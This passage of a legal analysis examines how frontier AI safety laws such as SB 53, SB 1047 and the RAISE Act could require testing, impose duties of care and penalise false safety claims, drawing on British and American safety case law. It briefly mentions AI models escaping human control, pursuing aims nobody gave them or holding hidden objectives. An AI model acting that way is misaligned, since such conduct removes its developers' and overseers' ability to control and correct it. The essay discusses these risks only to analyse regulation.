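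This argument is a persuasive reason to begin with process duties, but it is a weaker defence of SB 53 as enacted, because the law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them. The evidence is also hard to compare, because each developer reports against its own thresholds and in its own format. To learn whether four weeks of testing finds more than two hours does, a legislator would need every developer to record the hours and findings in the same way.

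First steps can also last a long time. Congress's first cigarette rule, in 1966, required one mild sentence on the packet, which the companies had lobbied for in place of stronger warnings. Bommasani and colleagues add that weak federal rules then overrode tougher efforts by the states. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, raises a similar worry about copying California's law nationally, since a developer could identify a catastrophic risk and have no duty to mitigate it. Someone who defends process duties as a source of evidence should therefore want the statute to specify when the legislature will review the evidence and what it will look for. SB 53's recommendations to the Legislature don't meet this need because they concern only who the law covers.

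### Knowing in advance whether one has complied

The third argument is about fairness and the competence of courts. A law that can cost a company millions of dollars should let the company find out beforehand what it has to do. A developer can check before a release whether it has published its report and finished the tests it promised, but it may not learn whether its model is "reasonably safe" until years later, when a judge decides after hearing experts disagree. A process duty also treats developers who behave identically the same way, even if one of them is unlucky and its model causes a disaster.

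A judge in a process case can decide most questions from records, without settling a scientific dispute or examining anyone's motives. Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic argument for ignoring motives in *The Common Law* (1881). He wrote that although the law is full of moral words such as malice and fault, courts usually apply an external standard, which asks what a person of ordinary prudence would have done in the circumstances. His example is a man who was born hasty and awkward and keeps having accidents. His neighbours suffer as much as if he had been negligent, so courts hold him to the ordinary standard.

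For AI, this means that skimping on testing puts others at the same risk whether the developer did it innocently or to meet a launch date. Holmes did leave some room for intent. In the law of criminal attempts, for example, he thought intent mattered because it made the act more likely to cause harm, not because it made the act wicked.

Holmes supports only part of the case for process duties. His external standard was mostly that of the prudent person, which is a substantive duty of care. His argument helps explain why a statute might ignore the developer's state of mind, but not why it should ignore whether the developer was careful enough. He also hoped that judges, after seeing many similar accidents, would turn the general standard into specific rules of conduct. Frontier AI has few settled practices and has produced few court cases, so a legislature that writes specific rules now must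 do so without that experience.

Predictability also depends on the wording. Massachusetts asks companies for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. That duty concerns process, but its meaning is open to dispute. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists the situations that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from initial start-up to emergency shutdown, and requires refresher training at least every three years. The fairness argument supports rules like the federal one but gives little support to a duty to "describe" how one "approaches" a subject.

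### The objection from cosmetic compliance

The best-known objection is that companies will produce the documents and change nothing else. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the law professor Kimberly Krawiec, makes this argument about corporate law. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an internal compliance programme. A court can easily see that a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a compliance officer, but it can't easily see whether they prevent misconduct. A company that doesn't intend to change can therefore adopt all three and receive the same legal benefit as a sincere one. Krawiec concluded that such laws risk deterring too little misconduct while encouraging companies to spend heavily on programmes that don't work. She also argued that lawyers and consultants help shape what counts as compliance, and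 profit from it.

Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes how this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how employers responded to discrimination law. When a statute uses vague terms, companies decide for themselves what compliance looks like, and they appoint officers, write policies and fill in assessments. Over time regulators and judges come to accept these measures as compliance, and the law ends up meaning what the regulated companies took it to mean. Waldman argues that this has happened to privacy law. The frontier AI laws are open to the same process because they took the framework itself from the industry's voluntary practice.

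Krawiec's objection applies less directly to these laws because SB 53 gives no general protection from liability to a developer that follows its framework. It would apply fully if courts began to treat a framework as proof of due care in other lawsuits, or if a later statute made it a defence. A drafter can guard against both by stating that compliance with the framework is not evidence that a model was safe.

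Waldman's objection is harder to answer, and Coglianese and Lazer concede much of it. A firm may leave a hazard out of its plan if inspectors are unlikely to find it and it would be expensive to fix. But the reason for letting firms write their own plans was that they know about hazards inspectors would miss, so the theory is weakest for the hazards where it was supposed to help most.

Their remedies are more specific duties, detailed records, approval in advance, and inspections by the government or outside auditors. Each makes an empty programme more expensive to run, and a company gains little from faking a test if the fake costs nearly as much as a real one. But all these remedies depend on skilled staff. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, and Coglianese and Lazer report that those inspectors could judge whether a plant was following its plan but not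 whether the plan was any good. Early figures on whether required processes improve safety are encouraging, but they do not rule out other causes.

### The objection from compelled speech

Developers in the United States can also raise a First Amendment objection to a duty to publish risk assessments, because the amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. The most relevant rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

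The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report to the Attorney General twice a year. They didn't have to adopt any definition of hate speech, disinformation or four other categories of content, but they had to state whether and how they defined each one, describe their policies on it, and count the posts they had flagged. The trial court upheld the law under a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Under that test, a state may compel factual and uncontroversial statements in commercial speech if the requirement reasonably relates to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome.

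The appeals court held that the reports were probably not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that these provisions would probably fail. Its central reason, quoted in Goldman's (2024) *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, was that the law made each company reveal its "policy opinion about contentious issues". The ruling covered even the statistics, because companies had to sort them by the contested categories. The court left open whether California could require companies to disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them without reference to those categories. In February 2025 the state settled the case and agreed not to enforce the provisions that the court had found unconstitutional.

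Three weeks before that ruling, the same judges had decided the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), about a law to protect children online. The law required businesses to identify material risks to children, document and mitigate them before children could use a service, and give the assessment to the Attorney General, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Ninth Circuit Partially Upholds Injunction on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*. The court objected that this made businesses "opine on potential harm to children" (quoted in Business2Community, 2024) and, according to AEI, said that the duty turned them into "censors for the State". It kept the assessment duty blocked but lifted other parts of the lower court's order. The ACLU (2024), which welcomed the decision, noted that privacy rules often survive when they do not depend on the content of speech. In March 2026,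 the same panel again upheld part of an order against the law and lifted part of it, in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

SB 53 looks uncomfortably similar to the children's law because it also requires companies to assess risks, describe their mitigations and send material to the state, but its subject matter is different. As EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) explains, the children's law's assessment requirement failed because it asked companies whether their handling of data might lead children to harmful content, much of which was lawful speech. Asking a developer how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons does not make the developer a censor in the same way. The state could also argue that frameworks are commercial speech, since developers published them before any law required it, presumably in part to reassure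 customers. The trial court in *X Corp.* had found no such economic motive for the moderation reports.

However, experts disagree about how likely a model is to escape human control, so a developer could argue that a compelled opinion on the subject is not "uncontroversial". The table's ranking of the main kinds of AI duty is inferred from the two 2024 rulings, which were preliminary and do not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

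| Duty | Why it is more or less exposed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Run a specified test or follow the framework | Mainly regulates conduct | Low |
| Keep test logs | Records facts and requires no opinion | Low |
| Publish a model's release date and restrictions | Resembles disclosure of terms of service | Fairly low |
| Report a safety incident | Factual, but a category such as "deceptive techniques" needs judgment | Fairly low |
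| Describe how the framework handles each listed risk | Resembles the reports on moderation policies, though the topics are more technical | Moderate |
| Publish conclusions about how dangerous a model is | Closest to giving an opinion on potential harm | Highest |

Filing a document with the regulator instead of publishing it may not help, because both California laws required companies to report to the Attorney General. Goldman thinks that even the duty to publish terms of service, which the court left in force, has serious constitutional defects, so the higher rows may be at risk too.

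"Trust but verify" faces a difficulty because a developer's own conclusions about danger are among the most useful things it could disclose, but duties to disclose them are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. A drafter can limit the damage by putting those duties in a separate clause that a court could strike down alone. In *X Corp.*, the judges had to send the case back for a decision on whether the rest of the law could stand without the blocked provisions.

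### The two-hour test under two process duties

Suppose a statute says that a developer "shall conduct testing before release". The developer that ran the two-hour test has complied, because it did test the model before release. A court could find a breach only by reading "testing" to mean something like "adequate testing". It would then be judging the quality of the test, which the process view is meant to avoid.

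Now suppose the statute requires at least 80 hours of testing by at least two people who have three years' experience of adversarial testing and did not help to build the model. The developer has broken the law, and the regulator can easily prove it by checking the hours in the log and the testers' experience in the personnel files. The regulator does not have to prove that the model was dangerous, that the manager was trying to save time, or what the press officer believed about the announcement.

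The second duty is easier to enforce, but its numbers are arbitrary and will become outdated. Automated tools may soon try more attacks in an hour than a person could in 80, and the clause does not require a developer that finds something worrying in hour 79 to continue past hour 80. Coglianese and Lazer describe a compromise from food regulation, in which the agency supplements a general binding rule with detailed, non-binding guidance. The American guidance for fish processors lets a firm use other methods if it establishes scientifically that they are adequate. An AI regulator could similarly recommend 80 hours and require any developer that did less to explain why. Disputed cases would bring the scientific argument back into court, but the developer would have to make it first.

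Even the strict version can be met on paper without much testing. Two qualified testers could spend two hours on the model and 78 on other work, and the log would look much the same. The drafter could specify the number of attacks, the tools and the level of access, but each addition would make the clause go out of date sooner as well as making it harder to evade. A developer that met all these requirements in good faith and then released a model it had good reason to think dangerous would still have complied.

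## The case for a substantive standard of safety

Under a clause that requires only 80 hours of expert testing, a developer that learns in hour 79 that its model will help any user make a nerve agent could complete the last hour, release the model and still comply.

Supporters of a substantive standard think a safety law should not allow this. They want the statute to specify how safe is safe enough, either by limiting the risk a model may pose or by requiring a level of care. Tests, logs and frameworks would then count only as evidence of whether the developer met the standard.

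If a legislature sets no standard of safety, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, even though strangers bear most of the danger. A standard also adapts to new technology better than a list of required steps, because a court applying "reasonable care" in 2028 can ask what a careful developer would do with the tools available then. And it gives developers less reason to run short, undemanding tests by making them liable for dangers that a careful search would have found.

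American negligence law already requires reasonable care, and a statute can let a regulator enforce that standard before anybody gets hurt. Negligence claims usually have to wait for an injury, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer with $50 billion in assets that caused $500 billion of damage would pay at most a tenth of it.

### Three American attempts

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, nearly wrote such a standard into law. Its wording softened as it moved through the Legislature. The test in the first version was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, while a later version required "reasonable assurance" of safety. Opponents complained that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations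 of California's AI safety bill* points out that the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty.

In August 2024 Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, changed "reasonable assurance" in the bill to "reasonable care". Calvin, writing for an advocacy group that backed the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways, developers cannot foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in existing injury law. The change moved the test from how confident anyone can be about the model to what the developer did. A developer could take every reasonable precaution and still have no assurance that its model lacks a hidden objective.

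The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contained two substantive duties. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. A separate clause banned release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The ban did not mention care, so even a careful developer could in principle have broken it.

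The bill also specified how process would serve as evidence. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider:

- the quality of its safety protocol, the bill's name for a framework;
- how faithfully it had followed that protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

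The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer's defence without guaranteeing its success. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance easily, and the developer had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The developer also had to assess, in a yearly statement, the risk that following its own protocol would not be enough.

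The August amendments removed a penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties for developers to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous release.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention reasonable care. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable. The veto is therefore weak evidence that a duty of care is unworkable.

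New York's legislature passed a similar ban the following year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk. Unlike California's bill, it allowed penalties even if no harm had occurred or was imminent. It was narrower on misuse by other people, making a developer responsible for the resulting harm only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented it.

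Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law of March 2026 removed the ban, the annual independent audit and the duty to implement safeguards. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, had called the safeguard and release duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks. Their removal may also affect how courts read the rest of the law, because a judge asked to find an implied duty of adequacy in the RAISE Act will probably notice that the legislature removed an express one.

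Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a duty of care for a different harm, discrimination. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect people from any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of it. A company that completed the listed assessments and disclosures was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could rebut that presumption with other evidence. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law covers notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions, and has no general duty of care.

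No enforcer ever tested any of these three standards in court. California's suit against OpenAI includes a public nuisance claim, but that claim rests on older law.

### Britain's duty to do what is reasonably practicable

Britain has enforced a broad substantive duty for half a century. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens reported that the country had too many detailed safety rules, which encouraged people to think of safety as the inspectors' business. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which is built on a few short general duties. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires it, to the same standard, to run its business without exposing other people to risks to their health or safety.

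Breaching either duty is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt. Regulations under the Act add process duties, such as written risk assessments, but a good assessment does not excuse a dangerous workplace.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner was killed when part of the side of an underground road fell. The Board had propped up some of its roads but not this stretch, and it argued that propping all of them would cost too much. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and the miner's widow won.

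The *Edwards* test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth is therefore optional under Hand's formula but compulsory under *Edwards*.

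Suppose, with invented figures, that a model might enable an attack that kills 1,000 people. If the value of preventing one death is $10 million, the attack would cause a loss of $10 billion. Another month of specialist testing and repairs would halve the chance of the attack and cost the developer $20 million, including the delay. British courts have never set a number for gross disproportion, so the table uses an assumed threshold, where a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than ten times the benefit.

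| Chance of the attack | Expected loss avoided | Cost divided by benefit | Required under Hand's formula? | Required under *Edwards*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.5 million | 40 | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | 4 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The two tests disagree only in the middle row. Choosing the right row is the larger difficulty, because qualified experts could defend any of these three probabilities for a new frontier model. When the evidence can't settle which probability is right, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

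Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts that burden on the defendant. Once the prosecution has proved that the employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must show, but only on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Davies* (2002), an employer argued that the section violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because employers choose to go into a regulated business and know better than the prosecution what precautions they could have taken. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to frontier developers.

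### What the prosecution has to prove

*R v Chargot* (2008) shows how little the British prosecution has to prove first. A worker on a farm site died when the dumper truck he was driving overturned, for reasons nobody knew exactly, and buried him under its load. The defendants argued that the prosecution should have to identify what they had done wrong. The House of Lords held that the 1974 Act required a result, and the prosecution only had to prove that the defendants had not achieved it. Proof that the work exposed somebody to a material risk was enough, and the accident was strong evidence of such a risk. Lord Hope added that the Act was not concerned with trivial or fanciful risks.

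An AI regulator would hope to act before an accident happens. An earlier British case, *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), suggests that it could. Inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to prove only a possibility of danger to the public, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria or could have done so. A regulator could make much the same argument if tests show that a released model gives expert help with a weapon and that users can easily get round its safeguards.

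The High Court of Australia took a different approach in *Kirk v Industrial Court of New South Wales* (2010). Graeme Kirk's company owned a farm and left an experienced manager to run it. The manager died when he drove an all-terrain vehicle down a steep slope instead of using the road, and a state court convicted both Kirk and the company. As in Britain, the statute required employers to ensure safety unless they could prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. The High Court quashed the convictions, partly because the charges had not identified any measure the company should have taken. The defendants would therefore have had to prove that every conceivable precaution was impracticable.

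American workplace law is closer to *Kirk*. The federal "general duty clause" requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. In *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973), a federal appeals court held that the government must specify the steps an employer should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to be useful.

| Rule | What the state must prove | What the defendant must prove |
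|---|---|---|
| *Chargot* and section 40 | A material risk | That it was not reasonably practicable to do more |
| *Kirk*, under the old New South Wales Act | A risk and a specific measure that the defendant did not take | That the measure was not reasonably practicable |
| Australia's model safety law, since 2011 | A risk and a reasonably practicable measure that the defendant did not take | Nothing |
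| *National Realty* | A recognised hazard and a feasible, useful step | Nothing |

### When nobody knows what would have worked

These rules matter most for frontier AI when a model behaves dangerously and no expert can say which training method or test would have prevented it. Under *Chargot*, the developer bears the consequences of that ignorance because it must show that it could not reasonably have done more, which is hard if scientists cannot rule anything out. Under *Kirk*, the consequences fall on the state instead, because a charge is invalid unless the prosecutor can identify a missing precaution.

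*Kirk* is less of an obstacle than it looks. The offence concerned risk, so the prosecutor only has to name a practicable step that would have reduced the risk, not one that would certainly have prevented the harm. The step does not have to change the model. A developer can delay a release, admit only vetted users, or keep the model away from tools it could misuse, without anyone having to understand the model's dispositions.

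For example, in 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer. The federal safety agency cited the company under the general duty clause, and SeaWorld replied that its training programme already made close contact safe enough. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld the citation 2–1. Nobody could predict when a whale would attack, but barriers and a minimum distance would protect trainers regardless. The court also treated SeaWorld's own precautions as evidence that it recognised the hazard. In dissent, Judge Brett Kavanaugh objected that close contact was part of the show, much as tackling is part of football. An AI developer might similarly argue that its customers pay for the capability a regulator fears.

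That argument depends on how burdensome the precaution is, which limits how far containment can solve the problem. Withholding a model could cost a developer billions of dollars and deprive the public of its benefits. Under the *Edwards* balancing test, only a large and fairly probable harm would outweigh that burden, so experts would again have to estimate a probability. The case for a named measure is much easier to make when the burden is small, such as a month's delay or a closer look at one alarming test result.

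A drafter can choose between these approaches or combine them. An American legislature has more freedom to shift the burden of proof in civil penalty cases than in criminal ones. It could require the regulator to name a measure, as in *Kirk*, and the developer to prove that the measure was not reasonably practicable, as in section 40. Each side would then have to prove what it is better placed to know, since the regulator can see what other developers do, and the developer knows why it left the measure out and what it would have cost.

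### Objections from hindsight and foresight

After a disaster, people tend to think that somebody should have seen it coming. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this in a 1995 experiment about flooding. About a quarter of participants who considered the risk beforehand thought that a city should pay for a precaution. More than half of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to pay. A developer might therefore lose a case over a sensible decision because it turned out badly.

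Lord Justice Asquith partly anticipated this in *Edwards*, where he insisted that the employer must make the calculation before the accident, and a court should judge it from that point too. Dated records of what the developer knew help a court do so, which is a good reason to keep process duties alongside the standard. But people told to ignore an outcome do not reliably ignore it, so enforcing the standard before anything goes wrong is better protection. SB 1047's August amendments would have made this harder. By limiting penalties mostly to harmful violations, they would have sent more cases to court after a disaster, when hindsight is strongest.

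A second objection is that developers cannot foresee what autonomous systems will do. Reed and colleagues note that people's legal responsibility for the failures of an agent or a machine usually depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions they took. If a model's actions are unpredictable, a duty that rests on human foresight and control may be unworkable.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses other scholars' reply that a developer can foresee that models sometimes pursue aims nobody gave them, even if it can't foresee the particular way its own model will go wrong. Similarly, a zoo can foresee that a tiger might attack without knowing which visitor it will attack. Yao accepts that this is enough to create some duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the blame between developer and user. That is a serious problem when an injured person sues, but it matters less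 in a regulator's case against a developer, because the regulator doesn't have to apportion compensation.

California's AB 316 also rules out the simplest version of the objection. According to Yao, the law stops companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence.

### Who decides what is reasonable

Critics of SB 1047 also argued that reasonable care had no agreed meaning for frontier AI. SC Media reported an objection that the bill was "premature" because there were no standard security frameworks for AI models. Another critic asked who would evaluate reasonable care and suggested that a government board would be too slow to understand the technology.

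Industry practice can fill some of this gap. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an earlier version of the bill referred developers to the precautions and tests used for comparable models, and to practices that academic and nonprofit experts generally recognised. Courts do something similar in other fields. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned knitting workers who had lost some of their hearing to factory noise. Britain's Supreme Court held that ordinary employers had been entitled to rely on the government guidance of the time, but that two companies that understood the danger better should have acted sooner.

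Industry custom is a poor standard of safety when the whole industry is careless, and a handful of competing AI companies may all skip the same precaution. American courts can hold a company liable even if it followed custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because an entire trade can fall behind what prudence requires.

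The objection has also weakened since 2024, because California now requires every large developer to publish a framework. A court can compare one developer's testing with what its competitors have promised. A company would gain less from a vague promise, because a rival's promise of four weeks of outside testing would be evidence against it. But if companies expect courts to use frameworks this way, they have a shared interest in keeping all of them modest.

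Judges already decide cases about surgery and bridge design by relying on expert witnesses for the technical knowledge they lack. Frontier AI cases are harder because there are fewer experts, and many work for developers or depend on them for funding or access. Still, experts can often agree that a competent team would have investigated a particular test result, even when they disagree about how dangerous the model was. A duty of reasonable care depends mostly on evidence of what a competent team would have done, while a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk requires evidence of how dangerous the model was. This favours the duty of care as the main standard, with the release ban reserved for cases where the danger is plain.

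The developer will still face some uncertainty, and courts also require penal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. Under the 1974 Act, a defendant that ignored a relevant approved code of practice has to show that it met its duty in some other way.

### The two-hour test under a duty of care

In the two-hour test, the developer promised expert testing but let untrained employees do it. Under SB 1047, a court would probably have found that the developer did not take reasonable care, because it did not follow its own sound protocol and investigated much less rigorously than a careful developer would have. In the altered version, where the developer had promised only a brief test by whoever was free, the result would probably be the same, because the protocol's poor quality would itself count against the developer.

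If the model proved harmless, SB 1047 would have allowed no civil penalty, because the violation caused no harm and posed no imminent threat. Under New York's deleted duties, the state could have sought a penalty without any harm, but to use the release ban it would have had to prove that the model posed an unreasonable risk, and a bad test is not evidence of that.

Under a statute modelled on the 1974 Act, the regulator would first have to prove a material risk. It might commission its own tests, or argue that releasing any model this powerful without competent testing is dangerous. The second argument is less certain to succeed, because it treats ignorance about a risk as a risk. If the regulator proved a material risk, the developer would find it very hard to show that it could not reasonably have done more, since it had promised more in its own framework.

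*Kirk* would not be an obstacle here, because the missing measure is obvious. *Kirk* would matter more to a developer that hired good testers for four weeks, found nothing, and released a model that later caused a disaster nobody could explain. That developer probably took reasonable care, but under section 40 it could still lose if it could not persuade a court that a fifth week of testing, or a smaller release, would have been grossly disproportionate.

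## Liability for a developer's honesty and intent

In the example of the two-hour test, the developer announced that it had "completed pre-release testing". A court could find that the company had tested carelessly without deciding whether the announcement was dishonest. Some people think a safety law should punish the dishonesty as well, because self-reporting fails if developers can lie without penalty. Others worry that developers would respond by disclosing less about their risks, and that compliance cases would become disputes about motive.

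### What each side expects

SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments, as ARI complains, so it has to rely on penalties for false statements to secure much of the compliance that inspectors secure in other industries.

Small penalties are poor deterrents to dishonesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exaggerated announcement earns a company an extra $2 million and the state has a 10% chance of discovering the truth. Lying is profitable unless the penalty exceeds $20 million (2 ÷ 0.1), but SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a penalty just above $4 million would be enough. Employees are the most likely to raise that chance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law lets them report a large developer's materially false or misleading statements about its framework.

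One objection to liability for false statements is that a developer can avoid it by keeping quiet. An engineer who discusses a model's dangers in an interview does the company little commercial good, and any sentence might later look misleading, so a cautious lawyer will advise against the interview. SB 53 limits this silence only where it requires disclosure, as in the transparency report. Congress faced the same problem with company forecasts. In 1995 it protected forecasts from private securities suits if they came with meaningful warnings, or if the investor could not prove that the speaker knew they were false. Companies now accompany their forecasts with pages of standard warnings that few investors read.

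Proving a state of mind is also slow. The company may claim legal privilege over emails the state demands, and a dispute that could have been settled with a log and a framework may take years. But this delay depends on the fault element, and some versions of misstatement liability hardly involve motive.

### The wording of SB 53's ban

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

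"Materially" excludes trivial errors, but SB 53 does not define it. In federal securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. SB 53 is not an investor-protection law, so a court would have to decide whose judgment of importance counts. For example, a safety researcher would care a great deal that untrained staff had tested the model, but a casual user might not.

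"Misleading" covers statements that are literally true, such as the announcement.

"Statement" covers statements made anywhere, including on a podcast, in a social media post or in a formal report. It probably does not cover silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a similar ban in securities law applies to half-truths but not to pure omissions. If the developer had announced nothing, the state would have had to rely on other duties, such as the duty to summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report.

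The clause covers only catastrophic risk, which the statute defines by deaths, injuries and losses on a very large scale. A developer could therefore lie about whether its model helps with small frauds without breaking the clause. The ban applies to exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance, so a company could violate it by calling its model too dangerous to release, for publicity and against its own test results.

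The exception excuses a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exception among the September 2025 changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The exception protects a speaker only if they were both sincere and had a reasonable basis for the statement. Suppose a chief scientist privately thinks that a model can help to build a biological weapon, but tells reporters that it can't, which is what the available tests suggest. If the model later proves capable of it, the statement was false and made in bad faith, so the exception does not apply. If the model proves incapable, the statement was true, and the scientist's insincerity has no legal effect under this clause.

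SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith and reasonableness. Under California's general rules of evidence, each side must prove the facts that its own claim or defence depends on, and courts usually treat an exception as a defence. The developer would therefore probably have to prove both. If a court put the burden of proof on the state, the state would need to disprove only one, and it would normally choose reasonableness because it can disprove that from records.

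### New York's "knowingly" and California's perjury clause

The New York State Senate bill published in 2025, which the legislature passed, set a higher bar for liability because the enforcer would have had to prove what the company knew. Under the bill, a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents that the act required. A false statement did not have to be material. The ban would not have covered comments on a podcast about catastrophic risk in general unless the speaker mentioned one of the required documents.

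The final text of the New York State Senate bill (2026) replaces this clause with California's wording, including the good-faith exception. The amendments weakened the RAISE Act in most respects, but they made this clause easier to enforce, because the state no longer has to prove knowledge and can pursue statements made anywhere. In exchange, the maximum penalties fell. The final act also penalises large developers for filing false ownership or contact details with the state, regardless of fault and with no good-faith exception. Strict liability does less harm there because any company can check those details about itself.

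California had earlier considered a criminal penalty. The July 2024 version of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury". Perjury is a felony in California, punishable by up to four years' imprisonment.

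Critics claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to predict how people would misuse their models. Brookings replied that a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer wilfully stated something they knew to be false. Senator Wiener likewise wrote that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and juries convict even less often, because intent is hard to prove, though some feared that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury provision.

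The officers had some reason to worry, although the critics were wrong about mistaken predictions. Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a lie. It might have applied to an officer who certified compliance without checking. The certificate also covered matters of judgment, such as whether the company's safeguards were "reasonable", which an officer cannot know in the way they know a fact such as a date.

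The August amendments replaced the certificates with "statements of compliance" submitted to the Attorney General. According to Calvin, the ordinary law on false documents given to public agencies would have applied to these statements, and auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations would have faced civil penalties. Brookings thought the change might make little difference because convictions are rare. But having to sign personally can change behaviour even if nobody is convicted. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, and many ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates first. An officer who had to sign a statement about the two-hour test might have asked who the testers were.

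### The announcement under five fault elements

Suppose the state can prove that the statement "completed pre-release testing" was misleading and that the error was material. The table compares the two people who might have written the statement, the press officer who saw only the title page of the test report and the manager who picked the untrained staff.

| Fault element | What else the state must prove | Main evidence | Press officer wrote it | Manager wrote it |
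|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | Nothing | Announcement, framework, test log | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | A careful company would have checked the claim | Review procedures, access to the log, competitors' practice | Probably liable | Liable |
| Good-faith exception | Probably nothing; the developer must prove honest belief and reasonable grounds | Drafts, records of checks, the writer's testimony | Probably liable, because nobody checked | Liable |
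| Knowledge | Somebody whose knowledge counts as the company's knew that the statement was misleading | Emails, briefing notes, records of who read the report | Doubtful | Liable if the manager knew what the framework promised |
| Intent to deceive | The company's representative wanted readers to believe something false | Edits between drafts, motive, testimony | Probably not liable | Uncertain |

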